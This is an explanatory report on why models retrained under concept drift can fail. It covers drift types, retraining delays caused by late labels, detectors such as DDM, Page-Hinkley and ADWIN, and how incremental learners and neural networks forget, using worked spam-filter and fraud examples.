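# Why Models Retrained Under Concept Drift Can Fail

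## What concept drift is and why models are retrained

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a predictive model's inputs and what it predicts. A spam filter, for example, uses the words of a message to predict whether the recipient will consider it spam, and a credit model uses an applicant's details to predict default. Engineers fit such models to past examples and use them on new cases, assuming that the relation will stay the same. When the relation changes, accuracy falls even though the model itself has not changed. The usual remedy is retraining, which means fitting a new model to a chosen set of past data to replace the old one. Retraining often works, but it can fail. Most failures result from the kind of change involved and from how late the operator receives evidence of it.

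### Input drift and concept drift

A model predicts a target Y from inputs X. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it equals P(X) × P(Y|X), where P(X) is how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) is how likely each target value is for that input. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2013), Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues count any change in the joint distribution as concept drift. They call a change in P(Y|X) "real concept drift" and a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) alone "virtual drift". According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some authors instead call the virtual kind "data drift" and the real kind simply "concept drift". Similar terms suit the question of retraining better, so this report uses "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and "input drift" for a change in P(X) alone.

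Gama and colleagues mention a spammers' trick that shows the difference. Spammers may start to use a phrase such as "Facebook support", which until then appeared in legitimate mail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter lets through every message with this phrase because only 2% of them were spam in its training data, and that it misclassifies 1% of all other messages.

| Situation | Messages with the phrase, per 1,000 | Spam among them | Filter's mistakes per 1,000 |
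|---|---|---|---|
| At training time | 100 | 2% | 11 |
| Input drift: the phrase becomes common | 300 | 2% | 13 |
| Concept drift: spammers adopt the phrase | 100 | 60% | 69 |
| Both at once | 300 | 60% | 187 |

A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input. Its error rate on that input can therefore rise only if the correct answers for it have changed. Input drift leaves all these separate error rates where they were and alters only how much each one weighs in the average, which may go up or down as a result. Write e₀(x) and e₁(x) for the frozen model's error rate on input x before and after the change, and P₀ and P₁ for the two input distributions. Then

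change in average error = Σ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] e₀(x) + Σ P₁(x) [e₁(x) − e₀(x)]

where the left-hand sum is the part due to inputs and the right-hand sum the part due to the relation. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this decomposition to diagnose failing models. For the bottom row of the table, the inputs account for 2 extra mistakes per thousand and the relation for 174.

The split works only for inputs that occur in both periods, a limit that *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) builds into its method. A message unlike anything in the training data has no earlier error rate to compare with, and the filter's answer is little better than a guess. Input drift of that sort can do real harm, but often it does none. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) tested a fraud dataset of 590,000 transactions and found that 190 of its 428 input variables had shifted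 between the earlier and the later half, yet the model's performance fell inconsistently or not at all. With so many rows, a statistical test can flag shifts too small to matter, so a long list of shifted inputs is weak evidence that a model needs replacing.

A rise in error does not prove that retraining will help. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that a fixed model's error can change while the best available model stays the same, and that the best available model can change while the fixed model's error stays the same. Suppose spam among the "support" messages climbs from 2% to 30%. Letting them through now causes fifteen times as many mistakes, but it is still right more often than blocking them, so a retrained filter that can use only the phrase would do the same. If spam reaches 60%, blocking them is right more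 often, but it is wrong for the other 40%, so retraining reduces the 187 mistakes only to 127, still far above 11. The total number of mistakes can also stay the same while the best filter changes, if one kind of message becomes spam in the same week that another kind, which the filter wrongly lets through, becomes legitimate.

Hinder and colleagues also found that input drift alone can make a new model necessary for linear regression, because the straight line that best fits a curve depends on where along the curve the data lie. This does not happen with decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which fit each region of the inputs separately.

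### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

A regime, which many papers call a "concept", is a period in which the relation stays the same. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes the transition between regimes by the cases at which it starts and ends. The distance between those two cases is the width of the drift.

Abrupt drift has a width of zero, meaning the change happens all at once. For example, when a bus company introduces a new timetable on a Monday, a model that predicts arrival times makes errors from the first bus.

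In gradual drift, the old and new regimes overlap, and a growing share of cases comes from the new one. Gama and colleagues give the example of someone who reads property news first to find a home and later to find a holiday house, but who keeps returning to the earlier interest for a while. A training set collected during such a transition contains contradictory examples, all of which were correct when recorded. When the relation itself changes through intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out, the stricter term is incremental drift, though Dasari, for one, classifies continuous change in simulations as "gradual".

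Recurring drift is the return of an earlier regime, as when weekday traffic gives way to weekend traffic and comes back on Monday. Authors disagree over whether a predictable cycle counts as drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) lists the seasons as an example of recurrence, whereas *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) limits drift to unforeseeable change and treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. Whether a cycle changes the relation a model has to learn depends largely on the model's inputs. One fixed relation may cover the whole year for a sales model that takes the month as an input, but without the month, summer and winter become two alternating regimes.

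### What an operator can do

The operator can leave the model alone, which takes no work and is right when the drift does no harm. Many teams retrain on a schedule, every night or every month, whether or not anything has changed. Others retrain on an alarm, triggered either by a plain threshold on the error rate or by a drift detector, a statistical rule for judging whether a stream of errors or inputs has changed. Operators can also use an incremental learner, a model that takes a small update with each new case or batch instead of being refit from scratch. Gama and colleagues call scheduled and incremental updating "blind" because both discard old information at a constant rate even when nothing is changing, and they call alarm-driven updating "informed".

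Anyone who retrains a model must also choose which data to train it on. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) contrasts training on a sliding window, which keeps only the newest cases, with training on the full history.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) adds two responses that practitioners use routinely but most research on drift leaves out. An operator can raise an alert and keep the current model running while labels are too few or too unreliable to train on, and can roll back to the previous model if the new one is worse. The paper assigns every action a penalty measured in prediction errors, so retraining is worthwhile only if it prevents more errors than its penalty. If retraining the spam filter carries a penalty of 600 errors and prevents 60 errors per thousand messages, it makes up for the penalty after 10,000 messages, provided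 the new regime lasts that long.

### Test-then-train evaluation

The standard way to test a model on a changing stream is test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. Holding out a random part of the data, as is ordinarily done, would let the model train on cases that come after the ones it is tested on. In test-then-train evaluation, the model predicts a case, the true answer arrives, the evaluator records the loss, and only then does the case go into training. Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, write the resulting error as a running sum, Σ f(ŷₜ, yₜ), where ŷₜ is the prediction for case t, yₜ is the true answer and f is the loss.

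An error rate averaged over all past cases can hide a sharp recent rise in errors. If a model errs on 10% of its first 9,000 cases and half of the next 1,000, its overall error is 14%, which looks tolerable, but its current error is 50%. Gama and colleagues describe versions of this measure that count only a window of recent cases or give older ones less weight. They also warn that a single pass through the data tests a method on only one ordering, which may happen to favour it.

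The simple form of the procedure requires each correct answer to arrive before the next prediction. Gama and colleagues point out that in credit scoring the answer may take a year. Many drift detectors use the same record of errors, so a late answer delays both the score and the drift alarm.

### From the change to the new model

Suppose the filter handles 1,000 messages a day, labels from user reports arrive three days after each message, and both kinds of drift in the table begin at the start of day 0. For the first three days, the operator can't see any change in the error record because the new messages have no labels yet. By day 4 the operator has a full day's worth of labels, mistakes have jumped from 11 to 187, and the detector raises its alarm. Cabrera Martin and colleagues define the detection delay as the time of the alarm minus the time of the change, which here is four days.

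The operator now needs a week of fully labelled data from the new regime, which is complete on day 10. Training takes another day. The operator then runs a canary deployment, in which the new filter handles a small part of the traffic and the old one handles the rest. One day of traffic is enough to compare them, but its labels take three more days, so the operator releases the new filter on day 15. By then the old filter has made about 2,800 mistakes, compared with 165 in fifteen ordinary days.

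The label delay lengthens this timeline twice, before the alarm and during the check. Sadeghian and colleagues design their system around this delay, so tests on the inputs alone run live, while anything that needs labels lags by the label delay. Slow release can also reduce the number of retrains. In Dasari's simulations, no retrain could start while another was under way. Retrains were planned every 500 cases, but each took 520 cases from trigger to release, so every other one was skipped and only about 10 of the planned 20 took place.

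So a repair can come too late. If the new regime lasts only two weeks, the new filter goes into service just after its data have gone out of date. Retraining too soon can also fail. If the operator retrains on day 4 using the latest seven days of labelled mail, six of those days predate the change. Of the 900 messages with the phrase in that window, 192 are spam, about 21%, so the new filter learns to let messages with the phrase through, as the old one did. The spam share passes one half only when at least five of the seven days come from the new regime.

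The new data may also be plentiful but wrong. When an upstream fault corrupts the inputs, the error rate rises much as it does under drift, even though the relationship the model should learn has not changed. Retraining then fits the model to the fault, as Sadeghian and colleagues warn, and the remedy is to return to the old model and fix the data feed.

Even when a window contains only correct, recent data, a model retrained on it loses what it learned about earlier regimes from the discarded cases. This loss is called forgetting. If the spammers drop the phrase after a month, the retrained filter keeps blocking "support" messages, 98% of which are legitimate, and the operator has to repeat the whole repair.

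An incremental learner needs no separate training run, though it still waits for labels. The size of each update is hard to choose. If updates are too small, the model reflects the old regime for a long time, and if they are too large, a chance run of unusual messages can make it unlearn patterns it had right. Sliding windows pose the same problem. Gama and colleagues note that a short window adapts quickly but performs worse in stable periods, and a long one does the opposite.

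Neural-network theorists call this trade-off the "stability-plasticity dilemma", a phrase that Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces to a 1980 work. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, write that any system that learns to recognise patterns must be plastic enough to learn significant new events and stable enough that irrelevant or often repeated ones do not erode what it has learned. To add new categories without erasing old ones, their network paired a subsystem for familiar patterns with another that reset it when an unfamiliar pattern appeared. Concept drift is harder in one respect, because the same input now has a different answer and the model must replace some of what it learned. Grossberg also allows for such cases, giving the example that the settings that control an infant's movements should not survive into adulthood.

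## How drift detectors work

Operators who retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm rely on it for when to retrain and often for which data to use, because several detectors also estimate which past cases belong to the new regime. Most detectors take one number per case, usually 1 if the model's prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right, and compare recent numbers with earlier ones. They differ mainly in how they summarise the earlier numbers, which largely determines how quickly they react and what causes false alarms.

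The standard methods are old, but researchers still use them as baselines. Cumulative sums go back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page, the Drift Detection Method (DDM) appeared in 2004, and adaptive windowing (ADWIN) appeared in 2007. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten detectors, nine of which date from 2017 or earlier. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, chose DDM and ADWIN for their experiments because both are popular.

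### Error-rate charts

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced DDM in *Learning with Drift Detection*. The method treats a model like a production line whose share of defects should stay within limits. After each labelled case i, DDM updates the running error rate and its standard deviation:

pᵢ = mistakes so far / i,  sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

While the regime lasts, p should fall or hold steady as the model learns, and s shrinks as cases accumulate. DDM records p_min and s_min, the values at the moment when p + s was lowest. It then applies two tests to every new case:

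warning when p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
alarm when p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

After the warning, DDM starts storing incoming cases. If the alarm follows, it fits a new model to only those cases. If the error rate falls back first, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

This example assumes that a model's error rate is 10% until a change raises it to 30%, and it ignores noise by setting every running average to its expected value. If the change comes after 1,000 cases, s_min is 0.0095 and the alarm level is 0.1285. The running error rate has to rise to about 0.119 before p + s reaches that level, which takes about 100 more cases. If the change comes after 10,000 cases, the alarm level is lower, at 0.109, but reaching it takes about 310 more cases.

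The delay grows because p averages over the whole history. With ten times as many quiet cases, the margin above p_min is about a third as wide, but each new case moves the average only a tenth as far. If n is the number of quiet cases and d the jump in the error rate, the delay is roughly

(2/d) · √(p(1 − p) · n)

as long as it is short compared with n. The factor is 2 and not 3 because the left side of the alarm test already contains one s. The artificial datasets in the 2004 paper had only 1,000 cases per regime, too few for this weakness to matter much.

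The stored cases can also be too few to train on. In the example with 1,000 quiet cases, the warning comes about 50 cases after the change, and the replacement model has about 55 cases to learn from. With 10,000 quiet cases, it has about 155.

Right after a reset, DDM has the opposite fault and can raise a false alarm. The approximation behind its limits needs more than 30 cases, so implementations wait about that long before testing. But a model that errs on 1% of cases has a 74% chance of making no mistake in its first 30. Both recorded minimums are then zero, and the next mistake sets off an alarm. A longer wait reduces this risk but leaves the model unprotected for longer. Operators therefore tune the minimum number of cases and the multiple of s_min. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* searched for good settings among minimums from 30 to 2,000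 cases and multiples from 1.75 to 4.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes several methods that address DDM's weaknesses. The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM) keeps DDM's two tests but discards outdated cases and recalculates its statistics to address the problem of long stable periods. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) monitors the distance between successive mistakes instead of their rate. It suits gradual drift better than DDM does, but noise triggers it more easily.

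Another variant, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), lets old cases fade:

zₜ = (1 − w)·zₜ₋₁ + w·xₜ

where xₜ is 1 for a mistake and w is the weight of the newest case. An alarm follows when z rises a set number of standard deviations above the usual error rate. With w = 0.2, a value that Khan and Sadaoui pass on, the last five cases carry two thirds of the weight. At a 10% error rate, z then has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a jump to 30% lifts it by only two standard deviations. A smaller w gives a steadier average and a later alarm.

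### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the mistakes in excess of the expected number:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − δ),  alarm when gₜ > λ

Here μ₀ is the usual error rate and δ is a small allowance that pulls the sum back to zero in quiet times. The Page-Hinkley test, a close relative, needs no known μ₀ because it uses the running mean x̄ instead:

mₜ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ),  alarm when mₜ − (lowest m so far) > λ

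The Page-Hinkley test in the Python library scikit-multiflow sets δ to 0.005 and λ to 50 by default, and uses a factor of 0.9999 to slowly discount old values, according to the library's documentation.

With those settings and no discount, a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30% adds about 0.195 per case to the sum at first. The sum passes 50 after about 290 cases if the quiet period lasted 1,000 cases, and after about 260 if it lasted 10,000. Detection is faster after a longer quiet period because the running mean moves more slowly towards the new error rate, so each case adds more to the sum.

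The threshold λ is, in effect, the number of surplus mistakes needed to trigger the alarm. Doubling it roughly doubles the delay, while a low value lets a chance cluster of mistakes set it off. The threshold also has to suit the scale of the signal. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of cloud workload forecasting, applied DDM, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley to a forecaster's absolute error. That error varies continuously, but DDM's formula assumes zeros and ones. In each of four drift scenarios, Page-Hinkley raised one alarm and DDM and ADWIN raised none.

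Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012) found in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* that Page-Hinkley reacts sooner when it monitors an error rate that gives old cases less weight. This weighting also raises the risk of false alarms.

### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) proposed in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keeps a window of recent numbers whose length changes with the data. After each new case it considers ways of cutting the window into an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁ cases. It raises an alarm if the two averages differ by more than a threshold:

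|μ₀ − μ₁| > ε,  ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ),  m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

where n = n₀ + n₁ and μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages of the older and newer parts. The parameter δ, different from the one in Page-Hinkley, limits the chance of a false alarm. When a cut passes the test, ADWIN drops the older part, and the window grows again from the newer one. The user does not have to guess a window length in advance, and the surviving cases can serve as training data for the new model.

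m is smaller than both n₀ and n₁, so the newer part has to reach a certain size however long the older one is. The following delays assume the same jump from 10% to 30% and use expected values throughout. ADWIN uses δ = 0.002, and Page-Hinkley uses its default settings without the discount.

| Quiet cases before the change | DDM | Page-Hinkley | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 104 | 294 | 226 |
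| 10,000 | 308 | 260 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 957 | 257 | 240 |

ADWIN's delay hardly changes because it averages the new cases separately, so the old ones don't dilute them. A long quiet period gives a better estimate of the old error rate, and the logarithm in ε, which allows for the larger number of possible cuts, grows only slightly. Widely used implementations replace ε with a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors, and they react sooner than the table shows.

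All three detectors can miss a small change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then rises to 12%. The Page-Hinkley sum peaks at about 13, below its alarm level, and then declines because by then the running mean has moved most of the way to the new rate. DDM's p + s never reaches its alarm level either. ADWIN can't establish a difference of two percentage points, however many new cases arrive, because the older part of its window is too short.

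Splitting a window also causes trouble when drift is slow. Suppose the error rate climbs steadily from 10% to 30% over 1,000 cases. The two halves average 15% and 25%, so neither matches the starting rate or the current one. Splitting near the end brings the newer average closer to the current rate, but bases it on few cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this the "window dilemma" and argue that an alarm shows only that two chosen samples differ. In recorded data, usually nobody knows when the drift happened, so the operator can't check whether the alarm was right.

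ADWIN also tests for change in both directions, so a falling error rate can trigger an alarm. This happens when a model is still learning, and an operator who retrains on every alarm would discard a model that is improving. Iovine and colleagues argue that only a rise in errors should count. Some detectors, such as the HDDM family, which uses similar bounds, offer a one-sided setting for this reason.

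### Distribution tests

The methods so far compare averages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For every value x, it takes the share of older numbers at or below x and the share of recent numbers at or below x, and it looks for the widest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|,  alarm when D > √( −ln α / n )

where n is the number of cases in each window and α sets how often a test may give a false alarm. A smaller α or a shorter window raises the threshold.

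The KSWIN detector applies this test to a model's errors. If each error is recorded as 0 or 1, the two distributions can differ at only one point, so D is the difference between the two error rates. With α = 0.01 and 30 cases per window, the threshold is 0.39, so a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30% will usually go unnoticed. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 takes about 115 cases per window. The test is more useful when errors vary in size. For example, it can detect when a forecaster starts making a few very large errors and many tiny ones while its average error stays the same, which a comparison of averages would miss.

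The same test works on inputs. Suppose 40% of last month's card payments were below $20, compared with 25% of this month's. D is then at least 0.15. With 300 payments per window and α = 0.01, the threshold is 0.12, so the test raises an alarm.

### Detectors that need no labels

Testing the inputs is the simplest way to look for drift without waiting for true answers. An operator can test each variable separately or, as in a method called D3, train a small classifier to tell recent inputs from older ones. If the classifier succeeds, the inputs must have changed. The operator tunes D3 by setting the sizes of the old and new samples and how well the classifier must separate them. Khan and Sadaoui note that D3's performance depends heavily on the classifier, and that D3 can identify only linear patterns of drift in the inputs.

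A test on P(X) cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged. When Cerqueira and colleagues swapped class labels in a benchmark without changing the inputs, the input detector ABCD(X) detected almost none of the changes.

A second kind of detector monitors the model's uncertainty. A classifier that gives a message a 97% chance of being spam is more certain than one that gives it 55%, and a growing share of uncertain predictions suggests that the model is receiving inputs it can't classify reliably. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) uses ADWIN to monitor uncertainty, because ADWIN accepts any numerical signal, not just error rates. The Margin Density method (MD3) tracks the share of cases that fall close to the model's decision boundary. STUDD uses a second model that imitates the first, and its alarm depends on how much the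 two models' predictions differ, which can be measured without true labels.

These signals fail when the model is confidently wrong. After spammers adopt the phrase "Facebook support", the spam filter's confidence scores remain as high as before.

The third approach estimates the error rate itself. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) develops it for card payments, where confirmation of fraud often arrives one to six months after the prediction. The paper's system, PRODEM, trains a second model, the "meta-model", to predict when the fraud model will make a mistake. Training focuses on errors in payments made after the period the fraud model learned from, because the meta-model will face such payments in use. On two private datasets from a payment network, PRODEM detected failing models before the labels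 arrived, and did so better than statistical tests and recent drift detectors. It also detected rises in false positives, which are legitimate payments wrongly flagged as fraud.

In the decomposition of the change in average error, a model that predicts mistakes from past cases estimates e₀(x), the old error rate for each input. Averaging e₀(x) over the current inputs, P₁(x), gives the error rate to expect if only the inputs had changed. For the spam filter, this estimate is 13 mistakes per thousand messages, which is correct if the phrase only becomes more common. If spammers also adopt the phrase, the estimate is still 13, but the true figure is 187. PRODEM's training on later periods can narrow this gap if new frauds resemble those the model missed before. A new kind of fraud whose inputs look like ordinary payments will still go undetected until the labels arrive.

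### False alarms

Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano (2022) warn in *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* that a false alarm replaces a competent model. Under DDM's rule, the replacement may have been trained on a few dozen cases.

Rare classes cause trouble for almost every detector that relies on errors. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, and a model misses a fifth of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments, for an overall error rate of 1.04%. If fraudsters change tactics and the model stops catching fraud, the error rate rises only to 1.20%. If this happens after 100,000 payments without drift, DDM would need about 81,000 more to raise an alarm, again in expected values, and the model would miss about 160 frauds in the meantime.

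One solution is to monitor the rare class separately. If DDM's rule applies only to the frauds, the alarm comes after 15 of them, or about 7,500 payments. The signal is noisier, though, because the share of frauds that the model misses has a standard deviation of seven percentage points over 30 frauds. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) describes DDM-OCI, a detector of this type that tends to raise false alarms. A later method tracks four rates: the shares of frauds and of legitimate payments that the model classifies correctly, and the shares of its fraud and legitimate predictions that are correct. But these rates can change without concept drift. If fraud becomes half as common, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent falls from 14% to 7%, even though the model flags the same shares of frauds and legitimate payments as before.

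The usual approximation for comparing two windows becomes unreliable when a window contains only a few mistakes. The Fisher Proportions Drift Detector therefore switches to an exact calculation when either window has fewer than five mistakes or fewer than five correct answers.

Input tests raise false alarms for other reasons. They respond to changes that don't harm the model, and testing every variable separately creates more chances for error. With the 428 input variables in Dasari's fraud data and α = 0.01, each round of tests would give about four alarms even if nothing had changed. Requiring stronger evidence from each variable reduces that number, but it makes real shifts harder to detect.

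For detectors that monitor errors, the choice of model matters as much as the settings. On one stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged 238,000 cases between false alarms when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, but only 1,400 when it monitored a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. The detectors' formulas also assume that mistakes occur independently, but in many real streams they come in runs. For example, a holiday weekend can produce several days of unusual payments, and the resulting run of mistakes can push a sum or a window average over its threshold although the old regime is about to resume.

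## How incremental learners update and forget

Incremental learners update without a drift alarm, so they begin to adapt when the first labels from a new regime arrive. These updates also gradually erase what the models learned earlier.

### One number that follows a target

The simplest incremental learner stores a single number, w, as its estimate of a target. It moves w part of the way towards each new observation y:

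w ← w + η(y − w)

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. After n observations, the rule gives

wₙ = η·yₙ + η(1 − η)·yₙ₋₁ + η(1 − η)²·yₙ₋₂ + … + (1 − η)ⁿ·w₀

so w is an average of everything observed so far, in which each observation's weight shrinks by the factor 1 − η with every new case. This is the formula of the EWMA detector, applied to the target instead of to a model's mistakes.

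Suppose the target has been +1 for a long time and then flips to −1. After n cases following the flip, the estimate is on average −1 + 2(1 − η)ⁿ, which turns negative once (1 − η)ⁿ falls below one half. That takes 69 cases with η = 0.01 and 7 with η = 0.1.

Faster adaptation makes the estimate noisier. If the observations scatter independently around the target with variance σ², the variance of the estimate w settles at σ²·η/(2 − η). Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives this formula for monitoring factory output.

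| η | Cases until the estimate changes sign | Share of the noise variance in the estimate | Cases until the old regime has under 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 5.3% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.5% | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.05% | 4,603 |

A low learning rate delays forgetting but does not prevent it. With η = 0.001, after 5,000 cases of the new regime the old one keeps about 0.7% of the weight. If the target then returns to +1, the estimate changes sign after 687 cases, six fewer than the 693 needed by a learner with no trace of the old regime.

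Setting η to 1/n at the n-th case makes w a plain average, which weights all cases equally. After 5,000 cases at +1, this average needs 5,000 cases at −1 to reach zero. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as the loss of information a learner already had, as distinct from a change of belief justified by new data, and proves that exact Bayesian updating does not forget in this sense. The plain average is the result of Bayesian updating for a fixed target with normally distributed noise and a flat prior. It loses no information, but it is wrong for thousands of cases because the target was not fixed. Under drift, a learner that keeps all its information must also identify which of it still applies.

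### What other learners keep and discard

A sliding window gives all its cases equal weight and drops the oldest entirely as each new one arrives. The average over a window of 199 cases is exactly as noisy as the fading average with η = 0.01. After the flip, it takes 100 cases to change sign, compared with 69 for the fading average, because the newest cases count for no more than the rest. But after 199 cases the window holds no cases from before the flip, while the fading average still gives them 13.5% of the weight and stands at −0.73. The best window length depends on how fast the relation changes. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by a vote among the most similar stored cases, often use such a window on data streams.

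A Hoeffding tree, the standard incremental decision tree, stores no cases. Each leaf counts the input values and classes that reach it, and splits when the counts show that one input separates the classes better than the next best. With two classes and the usual measure, information gain, the measured advantage after n cases is treated as reliable if it exceeds

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at one in ten million, a leaf needs about 800 cases to confirm an advantage of 0.1.

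The counts never fade, so each leaf has the same weakness as a plain average. Suppose a leaf of the spam filter holds 1,000 "support" messages, 2% of them spam, and then 60% of new ones are spam. The majority in the leaf changes only after 4,800 new messages, or 16 days at 300 a day, unless another input lets the tree split the leaf sooner. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, that uses a change detector such as ADWIN at each node. When the errors at a node change, the tree grows a replacement branch and switches to it if the new branch is more accurate. The other branches stay as they were, so the tree forgets only where the relation changed.

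An adaptive random forest contains many such trees, each of which is trained on a different random resample of the stream and has its own detector. After a warning, the forest starts growing a new tree in the background, which replaces the old one if an alarm follows. The forest can still use its other trees in the meantime. Recovery takes time, though, because a young tree can't split until it has received enough cases, as Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*. Once the forest has replaced every tree, it retains nothing from the earlier regime.

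Weighted ensembles keep their old models and change how much each one counts. Learn++.NSE, which Ryan Elwell and Robi Polikar published in 2011, trains a new model on each labelled batch and then tests every stored model on that batch. A model with error rate ε gets a voting weight of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for an error rate of 10%, 0.85 for 30% and zero for 50%. To smooth out noise, the method averages each model's recent results before it sets the weights. A model from an old regime can lose its weight but stay in the store, and regain the weight when the regime returns. The store grows with every batch, so after a year of daily batches, 365 models have to score each new case. The weights are also suitable only if the next batch resembles the last labelled ones.

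Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, keep their memory outside the model. Developers train a large neural network once, on many synthetic tables, and then freeze its weights. To classify a case, the network reads it together with a set of labelled rows, called the context, and infers the relation between features and labels from those rows. The network adapts when the operator replaces rows in the context. The simplest policy adds the newest row and drops the oldest. Verma and colleagues found that this policy did as well as two more elaborate ones, one that reserves space for older rows from every class and one that discards redundant rows. The exception was a smart-meter stream with late labels, where discarding redundant rows helped.

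These models were the most accurate in that comparison, but they were also slow. The time needed to encode the context grows with the square of the number of rows, and the network encodes it again for every prediction even though only one row has changed. The most accurate model took 167 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, an adaptive random forest took 6.3 milliseconds and a Hoeffding Adaptive Tree took 0.3.

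The frozen weights cannot forget, but a context of recent rows loses old regimes just as a window does. Mixing regimes in the context does not solve this if they contradict each other. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, the model follows whichever regime supplied most of the rows.

### Why neural networks forget

A neural network usually learns by gradient steps, which move each weight in the direction that reduces the loss on the current cases. The one-number rule does this with a single weight, since its update η(y − w) is a gradient step on half the squared error. In a network, however, different cases share the same weights.

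Suppose a simplified spam filter scores a message as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Here x₁ is 1 if the message contains "Facebook support", x₂ is 1 if the recipient knows the sender, and each is otherwise 0. The filter labels a message legitimate if its score is positive. The first training messages are all type A, which contain the phrase and come from known senders. They are all legitimate, so their target score is +1. Both weights start at zero and training raises them to 0.5, so A scores 1.

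Then, for a time, only type B messages arrive. They contain the phrase but come from strangers, and all are spam, with a target of −1. Since x₂ is 0 for B, the updates change only w₁, which falls to −1. B now scores −1, matching its target, but A scores −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the filter would block A messages even though they are still legitimate. The weights w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2 would get both types right, but updates on B messages can't raise w₂.

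For a model of this kind, one step on B changes the score of A by

η × (error on B) × (x_A · x_B)

where the last factor measures how far the two inputs overlap. For small steps in a deep network, the same formula holds with gradients in place of inputs. Overlap is common there because every case passes through the same layers. A decision tree suffers less because a case updates only the leaf it reaches.

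According to *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026), one major cause of forgetting is that gradients for new tasks increase the loss on old ones. Another is that learning new classes changes the output layer and distorts the boundaries between older classes. Cossu and colleagues describe a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. After each new pair, its accuracy on the earlier digits is almost zero because it predicts only the latest two.

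In the example with A and B, only the mix of messages changed, so forgetting A only made the filter worse. But if criminals take over the accounts of known senders and A messages become spam, the filter should give up its old answer. Cossu and colleagues argue that forgetting is desirable in such cases. They also note that research on continual learning, which produced most of the remedies for forgetting in networks, rarely studies streams where new data contradict old data.

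### Rehearsal and its assumption

The table shows the score that the simplified filter eventually reaches under four training methods. The first two score columns cover the period when only B messages arrive and A stays legitimate. In the last column, A messages have become spam and the correct score is −1.

| Training method | Score of A (correct: 1) | Score of B (correct: −1) | Score of A after it turns into spam (correct: −1) |
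|---|---|---|---|
| New cases only | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Rehearsal, one old case per new case | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Penalty on changing weights | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Updates at right angles to old ones | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Rehearsal, or replay, stores some old cases and mixes a sample of them into each update. Here the stored A messages push w₂ up while the B messages push w₁ down, and the weights reach −1 and 2. Replay requires storage and extra training on old cases, and Sanati and colleagues note that both increase as the store grows and replay becomes more frequent.

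The method assumes that the stored labels are still correct. When A becomes spam, the old and new A messages pull the same weights in opposite directions, and the score settles at 0, halfway between the two answers. Cossu and colleagues warn that this kind of conflict can prevent a network from converging.

Old examples can outweigh new ones here, as they did when the operator retrained the spam filter on a window that began before the change. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) proposes replacing the outdated examples of the affected classes in the store with a small number of current ones. This requires identifying which classes have drifted and having fresh labels for them.

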